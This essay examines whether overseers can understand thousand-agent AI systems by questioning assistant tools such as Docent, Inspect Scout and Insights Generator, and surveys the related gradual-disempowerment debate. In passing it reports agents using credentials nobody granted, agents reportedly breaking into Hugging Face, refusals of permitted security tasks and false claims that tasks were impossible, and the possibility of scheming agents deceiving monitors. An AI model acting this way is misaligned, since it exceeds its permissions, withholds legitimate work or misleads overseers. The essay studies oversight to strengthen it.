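# Using AI assistants to question the records of large agent systems: can human understanding keep up?

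## Agent systems, the records they leave and how much there is to read

An AI agent is a language model (a program that reads and writes text) that uses tools to work on a task over many steps, with little or no human input between them. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can take an instruction such as "customers cannot pay on our website, find out why and fix it", then search files, run commands, change code and test the change for hours before it reports back. In 2026, AI companies put a thousand or more agents on a single job, and together these agents write more than any person can read. One proposed remedy is to let people question another AI that has access to everything the agents wrote. People disagree about whether this is enough for a person to understand such a system and be accountable for what it does.

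### How agents hand work to one another

An ordinary program, which developers call the harness, runs the model in a loop. It sends the model instructions and the history of the task so far. The model writes some reasoning and a request, for instance to open a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and sends everything back. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or time runs out. The research lab Transluce similarly defines agents as systems that call a language model over many turns and give it tools and a state that persists between turns.

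A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Willison (2026) puts the usual limit at around a million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. Results are often better below 200,000 tokens. A long task exceeds that, so an agent can give a second agent a short instruction, let it work with its own memory and take back only the result. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares this to using a tool, in that a prompt goes in and a response or a finished piece of work comes out. Agents cooperate efficiently this way, but they have trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

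Speed is the other reason to delegate. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) describes a lead agent that splits a job among other agents, which research, debug and build at the same time. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that this will become more common as tasks get longer, and that models will learn in training to start and coordinate copies of themselves. Developers now often write the agents' roles by hand.

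The largest well-documented case comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The researchers supplied 60 statements to prove, told the lead to split up the work and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. They gave no other guidance on how to organise, and nobody steered the run. The agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work in a shared database. In an earlier project on the same theorem, the first attempts failed because the agents themselves lost track of the state of the work.

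In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that models learned to organise work as well as do it, though he had expected that people would need to construct a group of agents carefully, much as they do a company. An overseer, the person who answers for what the agents do, may therefore start without an organisation chart and have to work out from the records who did what, and on whose instruction.

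### What the records contain

Suppose the agent repairing the payment page starts three helpers. One of them finds that a security certificate has expired. It tries to renew the certificate with a password from an old configuration file, fails, tries again and succeeds. Then it reports to the lead agent: "Certificate had expired, now renewed."

The transcript is the full text of that helper's run: the lead's instruction, the helper's written reasoning, and every command and result. It includes both attempts to use the password and perhaps a sentence on why using it seemed acceptable.

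A log is a list of events with times attached. It might show that the helper contacted the certificate service at 14:02 and again at 14:03, that the first call failed, and how many tokens each step cost. It need not show where the password came from. (Usage varies. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, apply "agent log" to nearly any record that the software around an agent produces while it runs.)

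A trace connects the steps of one task across several agents or programs. It consists of spans, each of which records one operation and points to the operation that triggered it. The pointers go back from the certificate renewal to the start of the helper, then to the lead agent, and finally to the person's original request. Without a trace, someone with three transcripts and a log has to work out from times and wording which event caused which.

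The message is the one line that the helper sent to the lead. It is the shortest of these records, and the lead sees nothing else of the helper's work unless it looks further, which is how delegation saves memory. But because the message leaves out the password, the lead's report to the overseer will leave it out too, even though neither agent means to hide anything.

Real systems do not always keep a full set of records. Wang and colleagues' survey found that developers thoroughly record an agent's individual steps, including its calls to a model, its use of tools, and the inputs and results. They less consistently record the links between agents, an agent's reasoning, and the permissions under which it acted. In the example, the stored records could well show that the helper used the password but not whether it was allowed to.

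### How much there is to read

If an overseer directs ten agents, each of those directs ten more, and each of those directs another ten, there are 1,110 agents in total (10 + 100 + 1,000). An overseer who reads only the ten top reports has read reports from 0.9% of the agents. A fourth level raises the total to 11,110 and lowers the share to 0.09%. The Fermat team was flatter, with a single lead over everyone else, so its top report came from one agent in a thousand.

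The share is far smaller when measured in words. If each of the 1,110 agents writes a million tokens, or 750,000 words, and each of the top ten submits a 1,000-word report, the overseer reads about one word for every 83,000 that the system writes. Information from the lower levels can reach the top only at second or third hand, after each agent on the way has decided what to pass on.

The alternative is to read everything. A thousand agents that write a million tokens each leave 750 million words. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary pace for prose, one person would need 50,000 hours to read them, or 25 working years of 2,000 hours. The table compares this with Martin's figures for the two Fermat projects: roughly 6 billion tokens for the first, which took dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days, and a third as many for the second, which had a team of 1,000.

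| What a person would read | Tokens | Reading time | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's output | 1 million | 50 hours | just over a week |
| 1,000 agents, a million tokens each | 1 billion | 50,000 hours | 25 years |
| Fermat, team of 1,000 agents | about 2 billion | 100,000 hours | 50 years |
| Fermat, first project | about 6 billion | 300,000 hours | 150 years |

These estimates are low. Martin's counts cover only what the agents wrote, but a transcript also includes the files and results they took in. Much of the text was computer code, which few people read at 250 words a minute. The Fermat team is also not the largest on record. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics'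 hardest* (2026) puts the effort at 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If each agent wrote a million tokens, reading them all would take 250 working years.

More readers would not solve the problem. The Fermat team produced two million tokens per agent over 28.7 hours. That is about 870 words a minute for each agent, three to four times as fast as a person reads. Keeping pace with the whole team would take some 3,500 people reading without a break. Each reader would know only a fraction of one agent's work and would have to report it to someone else, which would recreate the pyramid of reports with people writing them.

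Reading only a sample of the transcripts still takes a long time and can easily miss rare events. Ten transcripts of a million tokens each take 500 hours to read, a quarter of a working year. If five agents in a thousand did something the overseer ought to know about, a random sample of ten transcripts has only about a 5% chance of including one from any of those five.

People run out of attention long before they run out of time to read. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, reports a fellow developer's experience that running four agents in parallel for a morning leaves a person exhausted for the day. Osmani attributes this to the strain of keeping several problems in mind at once, making constant judgement calls, and not knowing what any one agent may be getting wrong. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, puts the limit for human supervision at "perhaps fewer than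 ten" agents. Both figures are practitioners' impressions rather than measurements, but even if the true limits were ten times higher, they would fall well short of a thousand agents.

The arithmetic shows that a person will see only a tiny part of the records, and that something other than the person's own reading has to select it. It does not prove that people lose control once a system passes a certain size. The head of a firm with 1,110 employees can run it without reading their mail. Some work can also be checked without reading the records. The agents wrote the Fermat proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the result stands whether or not anyone looks at the transcripts. Few tasks can be checked this way, however, and a valid proof is no evidence about how the agents behaved while producing it. Anthropic relied on other software to check their conduct. A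 classifier checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. Such tools are designed to catch the kinds of trouble their builders had in mind. A person could not learn from them why half the team spent a night on an approach that led nowhere.

### Asking instead of reading

Davenport wants the law to forbid large swarms of agents, partly because OpenAI's agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face. In Davenport's view, people must monitor agents themselves, and they cannot do so when there are too many to follow.

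The more hopeful proposal accepts the arithmetic but rejects the ban. It gives the overseer an assistant, an AI that can search the worker agents' records and answer questions about them. In the payment case, the overseer might ask whether any agent used a password that nobody had given it. The assistant searches the records, answers that one helper did so twice, and points to both places in the transcript. The overseer can then ask for a simpler explanation, ask what the password gave access to, or open the passage and read the lines around it. Going from an answer to the text it rests on is called drilling down. The exchange takes minutes, and early versions of such tools exist, including Transluce's Docent. The assistant's memory is also limited, to a million tokens at a time. The Fermat team's output would fill it 2,000 times over, so the assistant must itself search, sample or summarise.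 Still, it reads far faster than a person and can adjust its explanation to whoever is asking.

There are three main objections to the idea that a person who works this way can understand a large agent system well enough to be accountable for it, and can still do so as the system grows.

People may not know what to ask. The overseer above happened to think of passwords. Someone who asked only whether the payment page worked again would have got a correct answer and never learned about the password. Many things might go wrong in a system of a thousand agents, and the events that matter most may be of a kind nobody has anticipated.

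The answers also reflect the assistant's framing. Suppose a helper used a password without permission to get into a certificate service, then renewed an expired certificate on the second attempt. If the assistant reports only that "a helper renewed an expired certificate on the second attempt", the overseer closes the matter. If it reports that "a helper used a password without permission to get into a certificate service", the overseer starts an inquiry. Both reports are true. Someone who had read the transcript could object to either wording, but the overseer turned to the assistant because reading the transcripts wasn't feasible.

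Checking an assistant's answers may also take more work as the system grows. A person can verify in a minute that one helper used a password twice, by opening the relevant passage. No single passage can confirm that no other agent did anything similar, and a person who wanted to confirm it by reading would face the 50,000 hours again. A second assistant could repeat the search, but the overseer would then have to trust that assistant. Such negative claims come up in practice. Davenport recounts that after the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its agents had drawn on the data of a human researcher who was close to a solution.

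## The case that people can keep up by asking

People have always run large undertakings without reading everything their staff wrote. The hopeful view of agent systems starts from there. Different people have supplied different parts of the argument, which together run as follows:

1. Nearly everything a worker agent does passes through text that software can store, so the records are close to complete.
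2. An assistant, or many copies of one, can read all of them.
3. An intent-aligned assistant, meaning one that tries to do what the person it serves wants, answers that person's questions honestly.
4. The assistant can fit each answer to what the person already knows and link each claim to the passage that supports it.
5. Heads of large organisations already answer for work they have never seen, and they do so by asking.

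The conclusion is that an overseer with such an assistant can understand an agent system well enough to take responsibility for it, and can keep doing so as the system grows because more copies of the assistant can read more records.

Agents can leave a much fuller record of their work than people do. Colleagues often make decisions in conversations that nobody records, and nobody can look up what an engineer was thinking last March. An agent's requests all pass through its harness, which can store them. The volume of these records is also less of an obstacle to software than to people. A single collection of transcripts in Transluce's tool Docent can hold 400 million tokens, according to *Oversight Assistants*, an essay by Transluce's co-founder Jacob Steinhardt. Four hundred copies of an assistant could each read a million of those tokens in parallel, though something would then have to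 combine their notes.

Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) shows asking at its best. Terminal-Bench tests how well AI models complete complex tasks by typing commands to a computer. On its public leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. Transluce reran the test, got a gap of 11.4 points, and used Docent to find a probable reason in under an hour. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of cases, compared with 29% for the older one, often during slow steps such as large software installations. Its instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher. The question was fairly easy because the scores had already shown a gap to explain, and a count of the timeouts could support the answer.

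The comparison with human leaders is also persuasive up to a point. A hospital director who hears that infections have risen asks the head of surgery, who asks the ward staff, rather than reading every patient's chart. If the answer seems incomplete, the director can ask for one ward's charts. An assistant could improve on this chain because it can read the charts itself and has no promotion at stake. But a director also hears from nurses who volunteer bad news and from outside inspectors, so asking is only part of how hospitals stay accountable.

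### Would leaders ask, and could they act on the answer?

A defence of asking came up in 2025, in a dispute over whether people could lose their influence over economies, states and culture without any AI seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen. In their account, economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work and thought. As AI replaces both, that need disappears, and competition pushes aside anyone who resists the change. They conclude that making each AI faithful to its designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent this.

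The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in the comments on the post announcing the paper. He argued that if people had AIs that reliably did what they wanted, they would ask those AIs where a proposed form of governance would lead, and choose something else if the AIs predicted that humans would end up powerless. He expected people to keep explicit control of organisations, to want honesty from the AIs that ran them, and to vote for a change if things went badly. He allowed that problems many parties must solve together might be an exception.

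Greenblatt's question, about where a form of governance will lead, is harder than most that an overseer of agents would ask. The person asking it has to rely on the adviser's honesty and judgement because no record can settle the answer, whereas an overseer who wants to know if a helper used a password can check the transcript.

One of the paper's co-authors replied by asking who the "we" doing the asking would be. On this view, chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they nominally lead in return for power, status and money. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, drew a historical parallel in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who had held absolute power became figureheads. If AI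 has a similar effect, a leader could get accurate answers and still be unable to do much with them.

Greenblatt had anticipated part of this in his comment. Institutions might delude many people, he wrote, but shareholders, board members and governments would care a lot about whether a change would take away their own power. He did not believe that very powerful people would wait until their organisations had already deluded them before asking for any advice. Davidson (2025) makes a similar argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* about the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment were solved, they could have truthful assistants that warned them of a catastrophe, and they would be few enough to coordinate. This argument makes it likely that somebody at the top will ask, but it is less reassuring for everyone else, since both Greenblatt and Davidson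 worry that power would then end up with a small group.

Other commenters doubted that people would seek good advice or follow it. One pointed out that Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have consulted the best economists in the world about price controls, yet either didn't ask or didn't listen. The same commenter argued that if the American officials who outlawed some COVID testing early in the pandemic had had an AI, they would have asked it what the standard procedure was, not whether to make testing illegal. Davidson also describes a way the hopeful view could fail, in which hundreds of companies compete to sell AI products and customers come to prefer assistants that play down the risks. The customers then treat warnings from more truthful assistants as attacks.

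An assistant might also have the answer but not be allowed to give it. The author who asked about the "we" imagined an AI that tells its user the government needs massive reform, explains that the law forbids it to advise on destabilising a government, and offers mental health advice instead. Greenblatt proposed that people have their own AI representatives, and accepted that his argument would be in doubt if good representatives were unlikely. The overseer of an agent system could face a milder form of the problem if the company that sells the worker agents also supplies the assistant and decides what it may discuss.

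### The objection from competition

Another critic in the thread thought that organisations would have no time to ask. Once AIs could simulate a human meeting in seconds, a firm that waited hours or weeks for people to reach an informed decision would not survive. The critic offered a simple model in which two teams of people and AIs compete, and the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The critic predicted that Team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

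Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, applies the same logic to rules that require human oversight. People who don't understand the decisions they oversee, and who know they will probably lose their jobs if they argue or slow things down, are unlikely to provide much of a check.

Greenblatt answered that he had expected only that people would ask for advice, not that they would do so instead of letting AIs decide. He also thought team B would do better to tell its AI to make the team's *people* as powerful as possible. B's AI could then compete exactly as A's does, while setting aside a tiny share of the resources to keep its people alive and deferring to them on how to use the resources in the long run. B would give up almost nothing, so even if the winner took everything, B would have nearly a 50% chance of winning.

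Greenblatt then worked through a case in which nobody had yet solved alignment. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three. B spends one month making its AIs trustworthy, which succeeds half the time. B stays ahead only if its lead was more than a month, a 2/6 chance. Its chance of winning with trustworthy AIs is therefore 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, a third of what it was before. He thought B would face such a delay only once, and suspected that the critic expected repeated delays.

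The critic had argued that strong evidence of an AI's trustworthiness would still take a lot of effort to get even if the AI was perfectly trustworthy, so people who skipped the checks would keep outcompeting those who did them. Recurring effort is the more realistic assumption for the overseer of an agent system, because every job produces new records and new questions. How much this matters depends on whether the agents have to wait. The Fermat team of 1,000 agents wrote about 12 million tokens every ten minutes. An overseer who spent ten minutes questioning an assistant while such a team carried on would lose no output, but would learn about any mistake after it had happened. If the agents must stop for approval before they spend money or delete data, the questioning delays their work, and a rival that doesn't stop will gain from the delay.

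Greenblatt's reply is a good defence of human ownership against competition, but it gives little support to the claim that overseers will understand the systems they answer for. In his best case, people can let their AIs make every decision, and what matters is who ultimately gets to spend the profits. Those people might stay rich and powerful without understanding what their agents had done.

Neither side was certain. One of the paper's authors, replying under Mowshowitz's article, gave the example of an arms race in which every side has its own AI diplomats. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race or find more sophisticated ways to commit themselves to threats. The author thought the outcome depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. In the same discussion, Duvenaud granted that AIs aligned to one person or organisation would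 eventually start working on the problem for them. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise pessimistic, thinks asking an aligned AI how to prevent disempowerment could work as a last resort, as long as nobody has already taken an irreversible step.

### Scaling understanding with AI

Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, the founders of Transluce, hold a more practical version of the hopeful view. They think the growth of AI can itself supply the means of understanding it. Transluce's founding letter, from October 2024, compares a person studying an AI system to an explorer in a vast cavern. Teams of AI agents map the cavern so the explorer can sense its overall structure and how the parts fit together. A larger cavern also gives those agents more to learn from. The letter named interactions between multiple agents as a long-run target.

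In *Oversight Assistants*, Steinhardt argues that an assistant with specialised training could become superhuman at oversight before AI in general is superhuman. Ordinary chatbots would reach that level only when AI in general does, which he considers too late. Specialised training could work because many findings about AI are hard to make but easy to verify. It may take a huge search to find a situation in which a coding assistant inserts malware into a user's program, but confirming a case is comparatively simple. An automatic judge can therefore score many attempts, and the assistant can learn from the scores. Steinhardt's evidence that small specialists can beat large generalists comes from a narrower task, describing what makes a single unit inside a neural network respond. A small model that Transluce trained for this did better than GPT-4, which was probably about ten times its size.

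Greenblatt's argument requires assistants that people can already trust. Steinhardt's requires less trust at the outset because people can check what the assistant finds. But it works less well for claims that nothing is missing, such as a claim that a summary of a thousand transcripts covers everything important. Steinhardt suggests comparing summaries in pairs, so that a summary that omits something important can lose to one that includes it. This works only if some competing summary includes what was left out.

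A commenter on the essay raised two harder cases: cheating subtle enough to fool expert programmers, and agents that learn to deceive the assistant. On the first, Steinhardt hoped complex behaviour would break down into simpler parts that people could verify. On the second, he hoped a powerful enough assistant would catch the deception. He also thought assistants much smaller than the leading models would be less likely to develop strange properties themselves. These are unproven ideas that Transluce is still working on. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan to train a model on a large body of experiments on other models, so that it can turn a question into a testable criterion and produce data that meet it, both in a way people can justifiably trust.

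Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, adds that people often need help to say what they are looking for. They disagree, for instance, about what counts as sycophancy. Docent turns a rough description of a behaviour into detailed criteria that experts can criticise. Steinhardt also proposes judging an assistant by whether, after a session with it, the person can correctly answer probing questions about the system and the system surprises them less often. This is a stricter standard than whether the person found the answers helpful.

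### What the case depends on

The argument at the start of this section relies on several further conditions, some of which came out only in these exchanges:

- The overseer asks about what matters, or the assistant brings it up unasked.
- The stored records contain the answer, including why an agent acted and what it had permission to do.
- The assistant finds the relevant passages, even when they are rare, and recognises a mistake that the worker agents did not.
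- The assistant is honest with the overseer. One commenter who shared much of Greenblatt's optimism still put the chance of scheming (AIs that hide their real goals) at perhaps 20% for AIs able to replace people. The same commenter saw perhaps a 10% chance of serious lying even without scheming.
- The answer's wording leaves out nothing that would have changed the overseer's mind.
- The overseer can afford to check the answers, even as the system grows.
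- The overseer has the time and the power to act.

All seven must hold for the same question. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would hold only 48% of the time. Real failures are not independent, though, and a good follow-up question can repair some of them.

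## How AI assistants answer questions about agent records

A large agent team's records don't fit into a model's memory, so systems that answer questions about them split the reading into many small jobs and combine the results. The steps are broadly similar across systems.

### From a question to a report

Suppose a company has run 1,000 agents overnight, and the overseer asks, "Did any agent use a password that nobody had given it?"

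The assistant starts with a structured query, a precise request to a database, such as "list every transcript in which the agent logged in to an outside service". Running the query needs no language model, so it is fast and gives the same result every time. If the query returns 200 transcripts but misses another because its login was not marked in the records, the later steps won't recover it.

A language model then reads each of the 200 transcripts separately and compares it with a rubric, a written definition of what counts. Whoever writes the rubric has to settle points the question left open, such as whether a password in a shared configuration file counts as one the agent had been given. For each transcript, the model answers yes or no and cites the passage it relied on.

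Suppose the assistant finds 14 cases. It calls the model again with only the 14 short answers, not the transcripts, and the model sorts them by where the agents got the passwords. Nine agents took them from old configuration files and five from other agents' messages. In most of the 14 cases, the agent's first login attempt had failed. That might explain the behaviour or be a coincidence, so the assistant goes back to the full set and checks whether agents whose login failed used such passwords more often than the rest. Finally, it writes a report that links each claim to the supporting transcripts.

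Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, part of the documentation for the Docent software, works through a similar case with 100 transcripts. Docent calls a model once per transcript to summarise the mistakes in it, then once more to sort the summaries into five to ten groups. It keeps these steps as a plan that a person can review. Splitting the work gets round the model's limited memory, but a mistake missing from the summaries can't appear in the groups. Transluce also notes that a step can cite only its direct inputs, so a claim about a group of mistakes links to the summaries, and the reader has to go back another step to reach a transcript.

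### Docent and the missing software

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Docent. It summarised each transcript, searched all of them for a behaviour the user described in ordinary words, and grouped the results. It could also restart an agent from an earlier point after the user changed something. The current version adds help with rubrics. Users can label some transcripts by hand, and Transluce suggests using those labels to improve the instructions for the model that judges the rest.

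The main example is InterCode, a test of computer security skills in which an agent has to find text hidden in a set of files. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 79 tasks five times each and succeeded in 68.6% of attempts. Someone who saw only this score might conclude that the other attempts failed because the tasks were too hard for it.

Meng and colleagues asked Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck, and noticed that the agent had often tried to use programs that weren't installed. They then asked Docent to list the missing programs by type. They installed more than a dozen software packages, including tools for analysing network traffic and reading text in images, and turned on internet access. When they ran the test again, GPT-4o's score rose to 78%.

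The second run makes this example convincing. A model that reads failed transcripts can nearly always offer a plausible reason for the failures, but the higher score showed that the agent's environment had held it back. The score didn't show how much each change contributed. In a shorter account, Transluce attributes the improvement to the packages alone, although the internet access changed at the same time.

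People did much of the remaining work. The agent still failed all five attempts at 11 tasks, and the researchers reviewed these by hand. Four of the tasks were broken. In one, the agent had to name the owner of an internet address, but the answer key was out of date because the owner had changed. The agent could solve five of the other seven after small interventions, such as a reminder to look at a file named "hidden".

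Restarting an agent with a detail changed can also show why it did something. In a test called AgentHarm, Anthropic's Claude refused to plagiarise a short story after an error message had revealed a folder named "harmful_tools". When the researchers removed the revealing words from the message and resumed the run, Claude no longer refused. People overseeing systems in real use will often lack this option, because an agent that has already spent money or sent emails can't undo those actions and repeat the run under different conditions.

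Without such a test, the overseer depends on the model's reading. Meng and colleagues warned that Docent's summaries often reported problems that weren't there. Transluce warns in its current documentation that a model asked to compare two transcripts will probably report a difference even if it isn't valid. It recommends asking for data instead. For example, to learn whether one model explores files less than another, users should have the assistant estimate the time spent exploring in each transcript, then make the comparison themselves.

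### Inspect Scout and the value of checking the reader

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built Inspect Scout with the company Meridian Labs. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the tool can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. It uses scanners, each of which looks for a particular pattern by matching words or asking a language model a question.

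In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend defining the purpose, organising the records, reading some of them, turning the question into signs that a scanner can look for, building the scanner, validating it and using the results. To validate a scanner, people label a sample of transcripts themselves and compare their labels with its answers. Someone who only types a question into a chat window skips validation and so does not know how often the answers are wrong.

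In their worked example, agents had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 security tasks. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents that had declined to continue, often because a step seemed "too dangerous". They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which turned up a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. They then had a model grade the transcripts on a four-level rubric, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials the model sometimes started working on the security task itself instead of grading the transcript, so they had to make its instructions clearer.

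On 400 labelled samples, the scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that are flagged), and its maximum is 1. When the researchers looked through the results, they noticed agents that had given up and claimed the task was impossible, so they widened the definition of refusal to include this behaviour. The F1 score could not show that the original definition was too narrow, because it measured only how well the scanner applied that definition.

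Refusals are fairly easy to recognise. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tried scanners on four harder questions, using GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and scored them on transcripts not used to develop them. F1 scores ranged from 0.74 for spotting tasks that an agent could pass by guessing to 0.14 for spotting tools that had failed through no fault of the agent. GPT-5.4 was better than Sonnet at spotting these failures and caught 74% of them, but its F1 of 0.27 implies that only about one in six of its flags was correct.

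Missing context caused some of the false alarms. In the benchmark CORE-Bench, agents reproduce published research, and setting up the software is part of the task. The benchmark's designers left packages out on purpose, but the scanners flagged the missing packages as a fault. In InterCode, missing packages were a fault. An agent's transcript can look much the same in both cases, so an assistant needs another source to learn what the designers intended.

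The scanners also found real problems that nobody seems to have reported before. In some CORE-Bench tasks, for instance, agents could read the answer in the code that draws a chart, without running the analysis. At this level of accuracy, a scanner is useful for helping people choose what to look at next, but its count of cases is unreliable until people have checked it.

### The Insights Generator

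*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Scale AI that separates proposing explanations from testing them. An agent called the orchestrator takes the person's question and sends out scout agents, each of which examines a small sample of transcripts and proposes explanations. The orchestrator picks the most promising and gives each to an investigator agent, which tests it against every transcript and labels it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The orchestrator can order further rounds, and only confirmed findings go into the report. The agents work mainly by running code that returns summaries and counts, so the transcripts don't fill up their memory.

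This is a sensible response to the problem Transluce describes. A scout may well find a pattern in ten transcripts that isn't real, but the pattern is then tested by counting how often it occurs across all the transcripts.

One group of agents used Python programs to help answer difficult academic questions. In 94 of the 112 wrong answers that involved Python, the program ran without errors but used the wrong mathematical model of the problem, so a search for error messages would have missed them. In 19 transcripts the agent had cross-checked its work, but none of the checks exposed the mistake.

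To test whether such reports are useful, Manglik and colleagues gave 12 professional software engineers an hour and a half each to improve the harness of an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six worked from a report by Insights Generator and six from a report by Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent that could also use helper agents. The engineers didn't know which system had written their report. The original agent solved 27.0% of a fresh set of tasks. On average, engineers with the Claude Code report raised this to 43.2%, and those with the Insights Generator report raised it to 57.4%.

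A gap that large is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016), but everyone in a group read the same report, so the study compares two particular reports. It also had no group that worked without a report. A related experiment, which used a coding agent instead of engineers, suggests that this omission matters. The coding agent raised the score from between 41% and 44% to 78% with no report or transcripts, and to 84% with Insights Generator reports. On a harder set of long professional tasks, engineers with the Insights Generator report raised the agent's score only from 19.4% to 20.5%.

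Twelve experts who only read the findings, without knowing which system produced them, gave the two systems nearly the same average rating, 4.25 out of 5 for the Insights Generator and 4.22 for Claude Code. The experts also agreed with one another little more than would be expected by chance. An overseer who reads a report but cannot test its advice is in much the same position, and may not be able to tell which of two reports is better.

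An Insights Generator report cost about $44 and took 48 minutes on the two easier sets of tasks. On the professional tasks, which have longer transcripts, a report cost about $174, or $19 with a cheaper model.

### Finding where a run went wrong

Who&When, one of two 2025 benchmarks that test a narrower skill, tests whether a method can identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. According to *AgentDrift* (2026), the benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and labeling the runs took experts roughly 85 hours. The best automated method at the time found the right step in 14.2% of runs.

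Finding the step where an agent went wrong is difficult because an early mistake often leads to more obvious ones. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, describe an agent that clicks on the wrong thing at step 12, lands on an irrelevant web page and spends the following steps trying and failing to recover. A model that rates each step separately tends to blame one of those later steps. Their method, SOAP, runs the transcript through a language model and measures how much each step draws on earlier ones. It then assigns part of the blame for a suspicious step to the steps it relied on.

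TRAIL, the other benchmark, has 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors of more than 20 kinds. An assistant has to identify where each error is and what kind it is. The best models scored only 11% when the benchmark came out, according to Manglik and colleagues. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, raised this above 60% by having GPT-5.4 judge each step separately and adding checks on the run as a whole. The same model did far worse when given an entire trace and asked to list the errors all at once.

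| Test | One model, whole record at once | Best method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed agent teams | 14.8% (GPT-4o) | 47.6% (SOAP) |
| Who&When, hand-built agent teams | 6.9% (GPT-4o) | 34.5% (SOAP) |
| TRAIL, research tasks | 14.6% (GPT-5.4) | 61.6% (Madvil and colleagues) |
| TRAIL, coding tasks | 1.4% (GPT-5.4) | 63.8% (Madvil and colleagues) |

These figures suggest that how an assistant divides up the reading can matter more than which model does it. The Who&When and TRAIL scores are not directly comparable. The Who&When scores give the share of runs in which the method named exactly the right step. The TRAIL scores give the share of reported errors that match a labelled one, so an assistant could score well by reporting only a few obvious errors and missing the rest. Newer models are now available and may do better.

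For many purposes, an answer close to the right step is good enough. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it names the decisive step or one of the three steps before it. By this looser standard, the best of six models reached 73.8% accuracy for automatically designed agent teams but only 32.8% for hand-built ones.

A crude guess can locate an agent's failure more often than a weak AI assistant does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always picking the middle step of a TRAIL trace identifies the labelled step in 10% of research tasks and 3% of coding tasks. GPT-4o, given each step's name, status and attributes, never identified the exact step.

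Assistants do better when they choose from a fixed list of problems and have all the evidence. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an AI judge looked for known patterns of failure in 50 research runs, using a structured rubric and all the files from each run. Its judgements matched those of human experts 92.1% of the time, but it missed about a fifth of the failures the experts had identified.

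The experts' labels are open to dispute because several steps may have contributed to a failure. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, that avoids this problem. It was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the 12,326 cases in which the error made the run fail. The cause of each failure is therefore certain, but every failure has only one cause, which is unlikely to be true of a large team of agents.

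### What a whole population of agents did

The Who&When test includes only failed runs, so an assistant taking it can assume there is a culprit to find. The helper that used an old password to renew a certificate would not appear in the test, because that job succeeded. TRAIL includes successful runs, but like Who&When it examines one run at a time.

The Insights Generator analyses a whole collection, but it was tested on collections of separate attempts at separate exercises. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly had models label the actions in 100 transcripts from each of three agent systems. Carrying out commands and other decisions made up 29.5% of the labelled actions for one coding system and 17.3% for another. These totals help compare systems, but they don't show how one agent's actions affected another's. In a team like the one that worked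 on Fermat's Last Theorem, agents build on one another's notes for hours.

Checking each agent's transcript separately can miss mistakes that are visible only when the transcripts are read together. Suppose agent A changes the payment page and writes, "B will test this." Agent B takes over and writes, "A has already tested this." Neither agent tests the change, but each transcript looks reasonable on its own. If one model checks A's transcript for mistakes and another checks B's, both report that nothing is wrong. The step that groups the findings then has nothing to group, and the overseer gets a report of no problems that night.

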